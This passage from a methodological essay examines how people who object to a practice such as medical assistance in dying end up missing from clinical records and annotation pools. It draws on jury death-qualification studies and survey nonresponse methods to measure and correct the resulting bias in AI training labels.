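Different clinicians may be missing from the records of different end-of-life decisions. In the Norwegian survey, 98 percent of respondents saw an ethical difference between withdrawing life-prolonging treatment and assisted dying. A doctor who refuses any part in MAID may therefore switch off ventilators regularly, so a list of objectors to one practice is of little use for auditing records of the other.

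Life support also leaves a different kind of record, because doctors on duty in an intensive care unit have to do something about each patient, and even continuing treatment is a decision recorded in the chart. A doctor who thinks withdrawal is wrong will probably still contribute decisions, unless colleagues take over those cases. The audit should then concentrate on who was responsible for each decision and how often, since one doctor may sign the chart for a choice that a whole team made.

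### Findings of ineligibility

Canada's reporting rules cover people whom assessors turned down for MAID as well as those who died by it, which makes the national data more useful than most. A data set of completed MAID deaths alone would contain only approvals. Italy's monitoring system starts from a questionnaire for each abortion performed, so a request that a doctor turned away leaves no questionnaire.

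Canada recorded 1,327 findings of ineligibility in 2024, up from 1,031 the year before, but Health Canada warns that the figure is probably incomplete. Many practitioners may not report a request if they never began a formal assessment or if the person was plainly ineligible from the start. The unreported refusals are therefore likely to include many of the cases that were easiest to decide.

The reasons for refusal depend heavily on the track. Assessors could give more than one.

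| Requirement the person did not meet | Track 1 refusals | Track 2 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Capable of making health decisions | 47.9% | 15.0% |
| Gave informed consent | 33.7% | 18.1% |
| Intolerable suffering that could not be relieved acceptably | 26.4% | 42.7% |
| Advanced, irreversible decline | 14.5% | 57.9% |
| Serious and incurable condition | 3.6% | 47.7% |

Track 1 refusals mostly concern capacity and consent, while Track 2 refusals mostly concern whether a decline is advanced, a condition incurable or suffering impossible to relieve, which are the criteria where assessors have most room to set their own limits. Refusals are also more common on Track 2, at 26 percent of reported requests compared with about 3 percent on Track 1. The missing judgments of objectors would therefore probably matter most on Track 2. A developer who reported one accuracy figure for all requests could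 overlook a large error on Track 2, because Track 1 makes up more than 90 percent of the total.

Refusals also vary a great deal between provinces. The percentages and averages here come from Health Canada's provincial counts.

| Province | Practitioners | MAID deaths per practitioner | Share of reported requests found ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | 1,261 | 4.8 | 7.5% |
| Ontario | 482 | 10.3 | 2.9% |
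| British Columbia | 195 | 15.4 | 4.0% |
| Alberta | 127 | 8.8 | 5.0% |
| Saskatchewan | 41 | 8.3 | 13.4% |
| Manitoba | 20 | 9.3 | 31.9% |

Manitoba had 1.1 percent of Canada's assisted deaths but 13.2 percent of its findings of ineligibility. Manitoba's assessors may be stricter, or its patients may apply earlier in an illness. The difference could also come from how requests are reported. In Ontario, practitioners report requests that end in an assisted death through a provincial body and report the others directly to Health Canada, so some refusals may be missing from the data. In Manitoba, practitioners report both directly to Health Canada.

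A model trained on the pooled reports could easily learn to treat a Manitoba address as a sign of ineligibility. The developer has to find out how refusals get into the data before treating a province's or hospital's refusal rate as evidence of its clinicians' values. Checking a sample of raw referral logs against the formal reports would show how many refusals are missing.

### Patients who reach a different clinician

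Clinicians who refuse to participate usually send patients elsewhere, as those interviewed in Saskatchewan said they would, so participating clinicians don't see a random selection of patients. In the national data, 51.2 percent of Track 1 cases reached the practitioner through a care coordination service, 22.9 percent came through another practitioner or a preliminary assessor, and 22.7 percent came directly from the patient.

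Those figures don't show why the patient needed a new clinician. A family doctor might have objected, lacked training, or followed the health authority's standard procedure. Among people who received MAID in 2024 and had asked before, practitioners listed 109 earlier requests as "not actioned" and 16 as cases where the person could not find a provider. An objector may have been responsible for some of these. But the table covers only people who eventually received MAID, so it leaves out anyone who gave up after the first doctor did nothing.

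Referral can make two clinicians look different even when they judge requests the same way. If every assessor approves 95 percent of clear requests and 50 percent of uncertain ones, an assessor who receives 90 clear requests and 10 uncertain ones will approve about 91 percent overall, while a colleague who receives 50 of each will approve about 73 percent. A developer might conclude that the colleague has doubts about MAID, although the gap comes entirely from the mix of requests each received.

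It can also hide a real difference. If an assessor approves only 30 percent of uncertain requests, but 90 of the 100 requests they receive are clear, their overall rate is about 89 percent, almost the same as the first assessor's. This may well happen, because clinicians with reservations can accept the straightforward patients and pass on the rest.

The skew may start before any formal assessment. An objector who takes a request seriously might spend several visits on pain relief or counselling before making a referral. Some patients will change their minds in that time, and others will die. The assessor then mainly meets patients whose wishes are settled and whose treatment options the objector has already explored. A model trained on the assessors' files would learn how they judge patients who have been through that process. It might do badly with patients who go straight to an assessor,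 and the files might contain no record of the objector's work.

The way a coordination service assigns patients strongly affects what the audit can establish. In British Columbia, 72.9 percent of requests reached prescribers through such a service in 2025. If the service gives each new patient to the next assessor on a rota, assessors should see broadly similar patients, and differences in their approval rates are informative about the assessors. If it matches patients with assessors who are comfortable with the patient's condition, the rates are much harder to interpret. The developer should ask the service for its assignment rule and the dates on which the rule changed.

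Institutions, as well as individual clinicians, refuse to provide MAID. In 2024, 1,343 people had to move to another location to receive it, 349 of them because of the policy of the facility where they were staying. Such policies accounted for 77.3 percent of transfers in Manitoba and 73.6 percent in Alberta, but only 4.2 percent in Quebec, where a 2023 law stops palliative care hospices from excluding MAID. A patient transferred this way may have a long treatment record at one hospital and a brief record of assessment and death at another.

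A developer with data from only one of the two hospitals would miss part of the record. The faith-based hospital's files might contain years of care but no MAID decisions, so its staff would not appear in the decision data, whether or not they objected. The receiving hospital's files would contain decisions but little of the history behind them. Linking the two sets of records would help, as would recording where each patient came from and why.

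### Outcomes that nobody sees

Who made the decisions still matters when a developer trains a model on patient outcomes instead of clinicians' decisions, because those decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem. For example, a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so nobody can tell from the records how the people kept in jail would have behaved. This is related to the problem of actions missing from the data, except that here both options appear in the data and each patient's file shows the result of only one.

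With MAID the gap is permanent, because when a patient dies after an approval, nobody can find out whether another treatment would have relieved their suffering or how long they would have lived. Patients whom assessors turn down may recover, decline, or apply again. Of the people who received MAID in 2024, 152 had been found ineligible on an earlier request. Their health may have worsened in the meantime, or a different assessor may have disagreed with the earlier finding.

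A developer could count such reversals as possible mistakes by the first assessor. This would find only cases where the assessor may have been too strict, because no later record can overturn an approval that the patient acted on. Many objectors presumably worry most about mistaken approvals, so a check based on outcomes would appear neutral but miss their main concern.

Visible outcomes can mislead a developer who wants to know whether assessors are right when they judge a natural death to be reasonably foreseeable. Among approved patients, only those who died before receiving MAID have a natural death that anyone can date. In 2024, people who died while waiting for a scheduled date did so a median of 19 days after their request. This seems to strongly support the assessors' judgment, but the figure excludes everyone who received MAID.

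But Track 1 patients who received MAID waited a median of only 15 days. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 approved patients would die naturally within a month, and that everyone still alive at the end of the month receives MAID. Every recorded natural death then falls within that month, although the other 700 patients would have lived longer. A model trained on those deaths would greatly underestimate how long similar patients would live without MAID.

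Withdrawn requests are slightly more informative. Of the people who withdrew a request and for whom practitioners gave reasons, 45.7 percent had accepted another way to relieve their suffering. Following them up could show how well those treatments worked, but these people chose to try them, and people who refused the same treatments might have responded differently.

Labels for individual criteria can be selective in the same way. An assessor who finds that a person lacks capacity can stop there, without deciding whether the illness is incurable. A developer who fills in that blank with "yes" or "no" invents a judgment. It is safer to leave the answer blank and to remember that most files with complete answers are approvals.

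Comparing strict and lenient assessors can recover some of the missing information. If the two see similar patients, the strict assessor will turn down some people whom the lenient one would have approved, and their later lives show what can happen to such patients without MAID. This works only if the patients really are similar, which referral makes doubtful. It also can't show what would happen without MAID to patients whom even the strictest assessor in the data would approve. Objectors who would have been even stricter made no decisions, so they have no refused patients whose lives could be followed.

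## Comparing people who accept and reject a practice on the same cases

An audit can show that objectors are missing, but their absence matters only if they would have judged differently. The most direct test is to give accepters and objectors the same items and compare their labels. If the labels differ, the developer can train a separate model on each group's labels and see whether the models behave differently.

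### Setting up the comparison

People who accept a practice and people who reject it have to label the same items under the same instructions. Otherwise a difference in their labels might come from the items, as with the two MAID assessors whose approval rates differed only because one received more uncertain requests.

The developer also has to ask people whether they object, rather than infer it from age, sex or religion. The question should name the practice, for instance "Do you think it is morally wrong for a clinician to provide MAID to a patient who qualifies for it?" A scale from "never wrong" to "always wrong" is more useful than a yes or no, because the developer can then check whether firmer objectors differ more from people who accept the practice in how they judge cases. The developer should then ask whether the person could apply the project's written rules despite their view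 of the practice. This helps distinguish people who would set the limits elsewhere, and still have a judgment to contribute, from people who would ignore the rules and so answer a different question.

Asking annotators about their beliefs can affect their labels. In his dissent in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), a U.S. Supreme Court case on jury selection, Justice Thurgood Marshall cited research finding that merely being questioned about the death penalty before a trial made jurors more inclined to think the defendant guilty. To reduce this effect, a developer can ask about MAID in the invitation and wait a week or two before sending any items. Alternatively, the developer can question half of the annotators before they label and half afterwards, then check whether the order made a difference.

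Most of the shared items should be ones where limits matter, since the two groups are most likely to differ on those. A few clear-cut items, such as the answer with the wrong minimum age for MAID, serve as a control. If one group misses that error much more often than the other, the groups differ in knowledge or care as well as in values. Showing each person a few items twice measures how often people contradict themselves.

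### How many annotators and items

The number of annotators depends on the smallest gap worth detecting. Suppose n accepters and n objectors label one item, and shares p₁ and p₂ of them call it acceptable. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

Researchers often aim for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap at the 5 percent significance level. The true gap must then be about 2.8 standard errors, which gives these numbers for a single item:

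| Accepters' rate | Objectors' rate | Gap | Annotators needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 50 points | about 12 |
| 60% | 40% | 20 points | about 95 |
| 55% | 45% | 10 points | about 390 |

Using many items reduces the number of annotators, though by less than one might expect, because a person who is lenient on one item tends to be lenient on the next. If ρ is the correlation between one person's labels on different items, then m labels from that person are worth about as much as

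m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

labels from separate people. If ρ is 0.2, 50 labels from one annotator are worth 4.6 and 200 labels are worth only 4.9. To detect an average gap of 10 points, the developer would need about 84 people in each group with 50 items, and still about 80 with 200.

The items are also a sample, so the choice of items adds error to the average gap. If the gap varies between items with a standard deviation of 20 points, this error is about 6 points with 10 items and about 3 points with 50. Fifty to a hundred shared items is therefore a sensible starting point, but the developer should estimate ρ from a small pilot.

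A permutation test is a simple way to check how easily chance could have produced the average gap between accepters and objectors. The developer randomly reassigns the tags "accepter" and "objector" among the annotators, keeping each person's labels together, and recalculates the gap. The developer repeats this 10,000 times and finds the share of rounds with a gap at least as large as the real one. Shuffling individual labels instead would treat 50 labels from one lenient person as 50 independent pieces of evidence and make the result look far more certain than it is.

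Testing every item separately requires more caution. With 50 items and a 5 percent threshold, two or three will appear to show a gap even if none exists. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each item would have to be significant at the 0.1 percent level.

When samples are small, a result that isn't significant is also weak evidence that the two groups agree. With 20 people in each group and one item that splits each group evenly, the margin of error on the difference is about 31 percentage points either way, so a measured gap of zero would be compatible with a large real one.

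### Training a model on each group's labels

For the second part of the test, the developer trains two copies of the same model, one on accepters' labels and one on objectors', using the same items, settings and number of labels for both. The developer then has both models label items that were not in the training data.

Two models can disagree because of random choices during training, or because any two groups of people differ a little. To measure how much disagreement these factors cause, the developer can randomly divide the accepters into two halves and train a model on each. If these models disagree on 6 percent of new items, and the accepters' and objectors' models disagree on 8 percent, objection has probably had little effect. For a fair comparison, the developer should train every model on the same number of labels from the same number of people, and repeat the comparison with several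 random splits.

Training can hide or enlarge a gap between accepters' and objectors' judgments. Suppose 90 percent of accepters and 60 percent of objectors would allow a certain type of post. A classifier that permits posts that more than 50 percent of its labelers would allow will permit this type whichever group supplied the labels, despite the 30-point gap. But if the figures are 52 and 48 percent, a classifier trained on accepters' labels will permit the posts and one trained on objectors' labels will block them.

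Chat models are even more sensitive. For the pair of replies where 70 percent of accepters and 20 percent of objectors would choose A, a reward model trained on accepters would score A 0.85 higher than the other reply, and one trained on objectors would score it 1.39 lower. With equal starting odds and β at 0.1, a chat model trained with the first reward model would almost always choose A, and one trained with the second almost never would. Even if 52 percent of one group and 48 percent of the other preferred A, the final chat models would choose it 69 and 31 percent of the time. A developer who looked only at the finished models could mistake a small difference of opinion for a large one, so it is worth comparing the labels and reward scores as well.

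Nobody would normally release either of these models. To estimate the harm from missing objectors, the developer should compare a model trained on the current pool, which has 10 percent objectors, with one trained on a mix that has 40 percent, their proper share. The estimate holds only if the objectors in the test judge as the missing ones would.

### Trials without jurors who oppose the death penalty

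The closest experiments on removing objectors concern American death-penalty trials. The same jury usually decides whether the defendant is guilty and, if so, whether to impose death. Judges exclude people who could never vote for a death sentence, a practice called death qualification. This also excludes them from deciding guilt, although their view of the punishment should be irrelevant to that decision.

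Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984), in *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict*, tested whether jurors' views on the death penalty affect their readiness to convict. They showed 288 jury-eligible Californians the same two-and-a-half-hour video re-enactment of a real murder trial. The dispute was over whether the defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar or the man had run onto the defendant's knife during a fight.

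Before the session, the researchers asked each person by telephone whether they could ever vote for death and whether they could judge guilt fairly in a case where death was a possible sentence. They dropped everybody who said they couldn't be fair about guilt. That left 258 people who said they could vote for death ("death-qualified") and 30 who said they never would ("excludable"). Everyone gave a private verdict before any discussion.

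| First verdict | Death-qualified | Excludable |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree murder | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Second-degree murder | 21.3% | 23.3% |
| Manslaughter | 48.9% | 26.7% |
| Not guilty | 22.1% | 46.7% |

Excludable jurors were about twice as likely to acquit. The two groups voted for murder at similar rates, so they differed almost entirely in how often they chose manslaughter or acquittal. Because one group had only 30 people, the size of the gap in acquittal rates is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of roughly 6 to 43 percentage points.

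The researchers then had most of the participants discuss the case for an hour in juries of twelve. Nine juries had only death-qualified members, and ten included two to four excludable members. The researchers discarded another jury because one member, an amateur actor, had dominated it with arguments from the play *Twelve Angry Men*. After the discussion, 13.7 percent of death-qualified jurors and 34.5 percent of excludable jurors voted not guilty. Both groups had moved towards conviction, but most of the gap remained.

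Members of the mixed juries also remembered the evidence slightly better, answering 9.2 out of 14 questions correctly compared with 8.5, and were more sceptical of some prosecution witnesses. Annotators usually work alone, so including objectors would probably bring little of this benefit to a labelling project.

The experiment helps explain how a moral view can affect what looks like a factual judgment. On a seven-point scale, death-qualified jurors rated the police eyewitness's believability at 5.5, and excludable jurors rated it at 4.2. When asked how probable guilt must be to justify a conviction, both groups answered about 86 percent, but people find that question hard to answer. *Death Penalty Attitudes and Conviction Proneness*, a companion study by Thompson, Cowan and colleagues (1984), concluded that the groups may differ both in how they read the evidence and in how much certainty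 they require to convict. A developer should therefore include some questions that seem to be matters of skill in the comparison, instead of assuming that objectors and accepters will agree on them.

Removing the excludable jurors lowers the share of first votes for acquittal by much less than the 24.6-point gap, because these jurors are a minority. Marshall's dissent put them at 11 to 17 percent or more of the people who could judge guilt fairly. Multiplying those shares by the gap gives a fall of about 3 to 4 points. The shift in the MAID example is 15 points because objectors are far more numerous and the gap is twice as large.

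### Earlier and later jury studies

One experiment with 30 objectors, most of whom had volunteered by answering a newspaper advertisement, would not settle the question alone. But Cowan and colleagues also reviewed five earlier studies, and all five had results in the same direction.

Hans Zeisel's study was the only one to use real verdicts. Zeisel interviewed jurors in Chicago and New York and collected 464 first votes. Because the jurors had sat in different trials, Zeisel allowed for the strength of the evidence by comparing jurors whose juries had initially split in the same way. In 10 of 11 such groups, jurors without scruples about the death penalty voted guilty more often than those with scruples.

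In a 1971 Harris poll, 2,068 adults read four short criminal cases, and people who could never vote for death convicted less often in all four. In other studies, the gaps were mostly smaller than in the 1984 experiment. Among 200 Georgia students, those without scruples about the death penalty convicted in 75 percent of cases, and those with scruples in 69 percent. When Sperry Rand employees listened to two recorded trials, the gaps were about 11 and 17 points, though few of the employees were excludable.

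One study found no difference when it compared conviction rates in murder trials with those in robbery and burglary trials, assuming that objectors had been excluded only from the murder juries. The comparison was flawed because prosecutors may need stronger evidence to bring a burglary case to court, or defence lawyers may work harder on a murder case. Either could hide the effect of excluding objectors, so objectors and non-objectors need to judge the same cases.

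Later work has mostly supported the finding. An article in The Jury Expert (2008) reviews research in which death-qualified jurors were more likely to convict capital defendants, including juveniles, and sentence them to death.

The share of people excluded may also have grown. *Capital Jurors in an Era of Death Penalty Decline* reports a survey of people who turned up for jury service in Orange County, California. At least 35 percent had doubts strong enough to exclude them, compared with 10 to 20 percent in older surveys. If the 1984 gap applied to all of them, excluding them would reduce first votes for acquittal by about 9 points. The gap may not apply, because the newer legal standard also excludes people with milder objections. Roughly a quarter of those surveyed also said they would be reluctant to convict if death was a possible sentence, so some might have failed the 1984 study's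 question about fairness.

### Why the Supreme Court allowed the exclusion

The Supreme Court considered this evidence in the case of Ardia McCree, whom an Arkansas jury had convicted of murder after the judge removed eight prospective jurors who opposed the death penalty. The jury chose life imprisonment over a death sentence. McCree argued that removing those jurors had made a conviction more likely. The Court ruled against him, six to three.

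Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion first examined the research. McCree had presented 15 studies, but only six tested the effect on verdicts. The U.S. Supreme Court had already seen three of those six in 1968 and called the evidence "too tentative and fragmentary". Participants in the other three were not sworn jurors deciding a real defendant's fate, and two of those studies involved no deliberation. None of the three could show how often the presence of one or more excludable jurors would have changed a jury's final verdict.

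The majority's most important criticism was that five of the six studies had not removed "nullifiers", people whose opposition to the death penalty would stop them from judging guilt fairly. Both sides agreed that courts could exclude nullifiers. In the 1984 experiment, about 37 percent of the people who would never impose death were nullifiers, so a study that included them could have greatly exaggerated how much the remaining objectors differed from other people.

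Marshall replied that the studies agreed despite their different participants and methods, and that the one study without nullifiers had still found the gap. Jurors' first votes also predict their later votes fairly well. As for the lack of real jurors, observing the effect directly would require two juries to decide the same capital case, which no state allowed. I find Marshall's reply on nullifiers persuasive evidence that a gap exists, but the majority was right that nobody had measured its effect on final verdicts.

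Despite these criticisms, the majority assumed that death-qualified juries were somewhat more likely to convict, and it still upheld the exclusion. It reasoned that the Constitution requires a fair cross-section of the community in the panel from which courts choose jurors, but not in each jury. It also reasoned that people whose shared attitude prevents them from doing part of a juror's job are not a distinctive group comparable to women or Black people. Opponents of the death penalty who will set that belief aside and follow the law can still serve in capital trials, and the others can serve in other criminal trials.

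The majority reasoned that a jury is impartial if each juror will apply the law and find the facts conscientiously. McCree's jury could have had the same twelve members by chance, and the majority could not see why that jury would be fair but the actual one unfair. It thought that requiring a balance of views would leave judges counting Democrats and Republicans, or young and old jurors. Arkansas also had a legitimate interest in using one jury to decide both guilt and sentence, partly because much of the evidence bears on both.

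The argument about luck is much weaker for training data. Any single jury can be one-sided by chance, but over thousands of juries those imbalances would roughly even out, while the imbalance caused by a rule that excludes one side would remain. A training set is more like thousands of juries than like one, and its average judgment can be wrong even if every annotator is conscientious.

Developers can also ask different people to answer different questions, which Arkansas did not want to do with jurors. An objector whom developers don't consult about whether a service should exist can still help judge what counts as a severe decline. The majority treated sentencing, where jurors have wide discretion, differently from guilt, where the law guides them more closely. That resembles the division between limits and skill, although the gap in the 1984 experiment was on the question of guilt.

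Critics still dispute the ruling. Nahoum (2026), in *Towards Death Disqualification*, argues that death qualification disproportionately removes Black people and women, and notes that support for the death penalty has fallen from about 70 percent around the time of the decision to 52 percent. Whether or not the practice is constitutional, death-qualified juries probably represent public opinion less well now than they did in 1986.

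### Beliefs and demographics in labelling studies

The jury experiment also shows why the developer has to ask people about the practice itself. Attitude to the death penalty predicted the severity of first votes better than anything else the researchers measured, with a correlation of 0.19. The correlations for age, sex and education were 0.07, 0.02 and −0.04, so a developer who compared only men with women, or old with young, would have found almost no difference. A correlation of 0.19 is still modest, and most of the variation between jurors had other causes.

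Research on labels has produced similar results. In 2022 Maarten Sap and colleagues asked annotators about their beliefs as well as their backgrounds. Annotators who were more conservative or scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

*Data Bias Management* (Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro, 2023) describes a comparable pattern in judgments of political statements. Annotators who voted Republican rated Republican politicians' statements as more truthful than Democratic voters did, at every level of accuracy that expert fact-checkers assigned. The reverse was true for Democratic politicians' statements.

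In both cases, the direction of the gap depended on the item. If the shared items contained equal numbers of statements from each party, the two groups could have the same average rating while disagreeing about nearly every statement. The developer should therefore calculate the gap separately for each type of item. With MAID, objectors might give lower ratings to answers that help someone apply and higher ratings to answers that encourage delay.

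Split-group training has a shorter history. In 2017 Reuben Binns and colleagues trained separate classifiers on men's and women's labels for offensive Wikipedia comments, and tested the models against each group's judgments. Like the split-group studies mentioned earlier, this one did not divide annotators by their view of a particular practice.

More recent work gives reasons to doubt that demographic groups differ much. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 75,000 labels from three language models with those from human annotators, on text rated for toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. The estimated chance that a model's label would match an annotator's ranged only from 46 to 55 percent across groups defined by gender, race and education. The group whose labels the models matched more often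 also changed from one dataset to another. Disagreement among the human annotators predicted whether a model's label would match any one annotator's much better than demographics did.

That is good evidence against a consistent demographic tilt in those models, but not much evidence on whether the human groups agreed with one another. If two groups disagree on 20 of 100 posts, and the model matches each group on 10 of them, it agrees equally often with both. Two classifiers, each trained on one group's labels, could still differ on a fifth of the posts. The researchers had no data on annotators' moral beliefs, but they cite a study in which personal characteristics explained less than 10 percent of the variation in annotations. This suggests that a developer should expect large differences between individuals within each group.

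### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts, which shows how much the choice of annotators can matter. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and checked whether the same person gave similar scores to prompts with similar wording or meaning. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for essentially the same thing.

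Annotators who contradicted themselves more often also tended to rate prompts as less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. The paper's abstract attributes the 13-point shift mentioned earlier to filtering, but in the detailed results it is the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would move the overall average by about 7 points. That is still enough to reverse many close votes, especially when only a few people rate each prompt.

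None of this measures the effect of missing objectors, because the researchers sorted people by consistency, not by whether they thought a practice was wrong. A firm objector may be among the most consistent annotators. Ideology, demographics and psychological traits did little to explain who was inconsistent. The researchers also left open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

If accepters or objectors contradict themselves more often on the repeated items, part of the gap between the groups may come from inconsistency. To check, the developer can recalculate the gap using only people who answered the repeated items consistently. If the gap barely changes, inconsistency is a poor explanation. Making that filter permanent without looking at whom it removes would be risky, because people who feel torn about a practice may have good reasons for answering less consistently.

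### When the objectors in the pool are the mild ones

Even a careful comparison can measure only the objectors who take part. In the MAID example, suppose again that half of all objectors would reject any answer that helps somebody obtain MAID, while 40 percent of the other half would accept this one. If everyone in the firmer half declines to take part, the 60 objectors in the pool all come from the milder half.

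| | Would rate the answer acceptable | Gap with accepters |
|---|---|---|
| Accepters | 70% | |
| Objectors in the pool | 40% | 30 points |
| All objectors | 20% | 50 points |
| Objectors who left or never joined | about 16% | about 54 points |

With 540 accepters and 60 objectors, the margin of error on the 30-point gap is about 13 points, so the developer would report a range of 17 to 43, which excludes the true gap of 50. Recruiting more people in the same way would only narrow the range around the wrong figure. If the developer knew that 40 percent of the population object and used the gap inside the pool to estimate the error in the pool's acceptance rate, the estimate would be 9 points, when the error is really 17.

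The 1984 jury experiment deliberately excluded the firmest objectors, those who said they couldn't judge guilt fairly. This suited its legal question because courts would exclude them anyway. A developer who wants to reflect a whole population should report the gap between people who accept and reject the practice both with and without those who say they would not follow the rules, because removing them is a decision about whose judgments count.

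The scale of moral disapproval can give some warning that the gap measured within the pool is too small. In the first of the two trials that the Sperry Rand employees heard, those who favoured the death penalty more strongly were more likely to convict. If firmer objectors in the MAID pool also differ more from accepters, and firm objectors are scarce there, the people who left probably differ even more. We can only guess how much more if the pool contains nobody at the far end of the scale.

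The gap between accepters and objectors within the pool is more likely to be too small than too large, because objectors who find the work tolerable are more likely to stay and those who need the pay may hide their disagreement. It can be too large if, for example, objectors join mainly to protest and reject everything. Finding no gap is the hardest result to interpret, because objection may make no difference to the labels, or the only objectors left may be those who judge as accepters do. The developer can tell which explanation is right only by getting labels on the same items from people who declined.

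## Getting judgments from people who declined

In the MAID example, 400 of the 1,000 people invited never finish the work, and the developer cannot learn from the other 600 people's labels how those 400 would have judged. The developer has to go back and ask them, which is much easier if the project recorded each refusal when it happened.

### Keeping a refusal log

A refusal log has one row for every invited person who did not finish. It records the stage at which they stopped, the pay on offer, the task description they saw, how often the project contacted them and whether they opened the invitation. The last item matters because people who never saw the invitation should not be counted as objectors. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021), a study of a Norwegian survey, found evidence that people who saw the invitation and turned it down were a different group from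 those who never saw it, and the two groups seemed to differ from participants in opposite directions.

People who do refuse can answer a few optional questions on the page where they decline:

- What is your main reason? (The list includes moral or religious objection, distress, pay, privacy and "I'd rather not say".)
- How often is it wrong for a clinician to provide MAID to a patient who qualifies, from "never" to "always"?
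- Here is one of the chatbot's answers. Is it acceptable?
- May we contact you once more, perhaps about a different version of the task?

The third question is the most useful because it measures the judgment itself. But the decliners who answer it are volunteers too, so the log can't replace a proper follow-up.

Reluctance among people who take part is also worth recording, for example by counting how many reminders they needed. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) uses ratings of how cooperative respondents were to estimate what nonrespondents would have said. In a 2024 American election survey, this noticeably changed the estimate of how satisfied people were with their lives. The method works only if the trend among reluctant participants continues among people who never answer, and it may not.

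Few annotation projects keep refusal logs. Eckman and colleagues observe in their 2026 course that machine learning researchers typically don't correct for unrepresentative labellers, and they recommend documenting how a project selected its labellers. A refusal log would also show who declined.

### Following up a random sample of decliners

In 1946 the statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed that researchers pick a random sample of the people who ignore a mailed questionnaire and put much more effort into getting their answers. According to Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*, survey organisations have followed up subsamples of nonrespondents ever since. The survey organisation NORC gives the example of the American Community Survey, for which the US Census Bureau selects a subsample of the households it has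 failed to reach by mail and telephone.

Suppose the developer picks 80 of the 400 decliners at random and gets a judgment from every one. Of these, 22 rate the chatbot's answer acceptable, or 27.5 percent. Because chance alone decided which decliners the developer approached, the 80 can stand for all 400:

estimate = (0.60 × 65%) + (0.40 × 27.5%) = 39% + 11% = 50%

This is the true rate for the target population, and the developer has found it without knowing who objects to MAID. The margin of error is about 5 points. Roughly 70 percent of the variance comes from the 80 follow-up judgments, so any extra money should go towards more of them. Following up 160 decliners would reduce the margin to just under 4 points.

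The calculation is simple, but getting answers from people who have already declined is hard. *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey* (Smith, 2009) describes a project that succeeded. Researchers sent questionnaires to about 165,000 nurses, and only 27 percent of those in California and 39 percent in Pennsylvania replied. They then offered money and a shorter questionnaire to a random sample of 1,300 nurses who hadn't replied, and 91 percent answered. Smith thinks the shorter questionnaire made the most difference. This suggests that an annotation project could ask decliners to judge five carefully chosen items instead of 200.

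The nurses who had not replied at first differed from the others in sex, race and national origin. In California, 10.6 percent were men, compared with 6 percent of those who replied the first time. But the two groups rated their hospitals almost identically. A developer who had compared only demographics would have wrongly expected those ratings to be biased. The follow-up did find differences on other questions, such as how burned out Pennsylvania's nurses felt.

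### When some people still refuse

The estimate of 50 percent depends on all 80 people answering. Suppose only 50 do, and 19 of them (38 percent) find the chatbot's answer acceptable. If the developer treats those 50 as typical of all decliners, the estimate is 54 percent. That is much closer to 50 than 65 is, but still too high, because only 3 of the 30 who refused again would have found it acceptable.

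People who never answer a survey can differ greatly even from those who answer late. After the 2020 US presidential election, the American National Election Studies (ANES) mailed a short questionnaire to 8,000 addresses from its main survey. *Correcting Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Turnout Estimation Using Callback Data* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that 48.3 percent responded. Among those who answered the first invitation, 87.9 percent had voted, compared with 81.9 percent of those who answered later. Official turnout figures imply that 42.4 percent of those who never answered had voted.

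Anyone who assumed the final refusers resembled the late responders would have been wrong about the refusers by nearly 40 points. Part of that gap may be due to people falsely saying they had voted, which would make everyone else look less likely to have voted. But the gap is too large to dismiss, and it shows the risk of treating a partly successful follow-up as complete.

Li and colleagues got closer to the official figure by assuming that voting had the same effect on people's willingness to respond at the first and second contacts. This let them use the difference between early and late responders to estimate that effect, and so how many nonvoters were missing. They estimated turnout at 66.5 percent, against an official 66.4, although the 95 percent range ran from 55 to 78. Nobody can test the assumption with the survey data alone, and it would be doubtful if a developer offered decliners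 a different task the second time, because the new version might remove what they had objected to.

### Nonresponse in election surveys

Election surveys can test whether careful recruitment is enough, because researchers can compare the answers with real votes. In *Why Are Surveys Struggling to Estimate Vote Shares*, Tyler, Hillygus and colleagues (2026) studied the main 2020 ANES survey, which underestimated support for Donald Trump. They considered four possible causes: people missing from the address list, people who did not take part, skipped questions and inaccurate answers. Trump's supporters were less likely to take part, and less likely to finish if they did. The difference in participation was large enough to explain the survey's error in Joe Biden's margin over Trump.

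This was an expensive survey of randomly chosen addresses. Enns and Marshall (2026), in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, give its response rate as 36.7 percent, compared with about 1.6 to 3.4 percent for other rigorous American surveys today. Both work for a survey company that also sells samples recruited without random selection, so they have some interest in arguing that random selection no longer guarantees accuracy. The finding about the ANES, however, comes from Tyler and colleagues.

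Small differences in cooperation also show up in telephone polls. *Reluctant Republicans?* (2022) looked at polls in 12 states before the same election and found that Democrats were 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate than Republicans and 6 points more likely than independents. The researchers adjusted for age, race, local support for Trump and other characteristics.

As far as anyone knows, none of these people had a moral objection to answering a survey. If political outlook can affect participation this much in a short survey about politics, a developer has little reason to expect a balanced pool when people object to the task itself.

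### Randomising the pay

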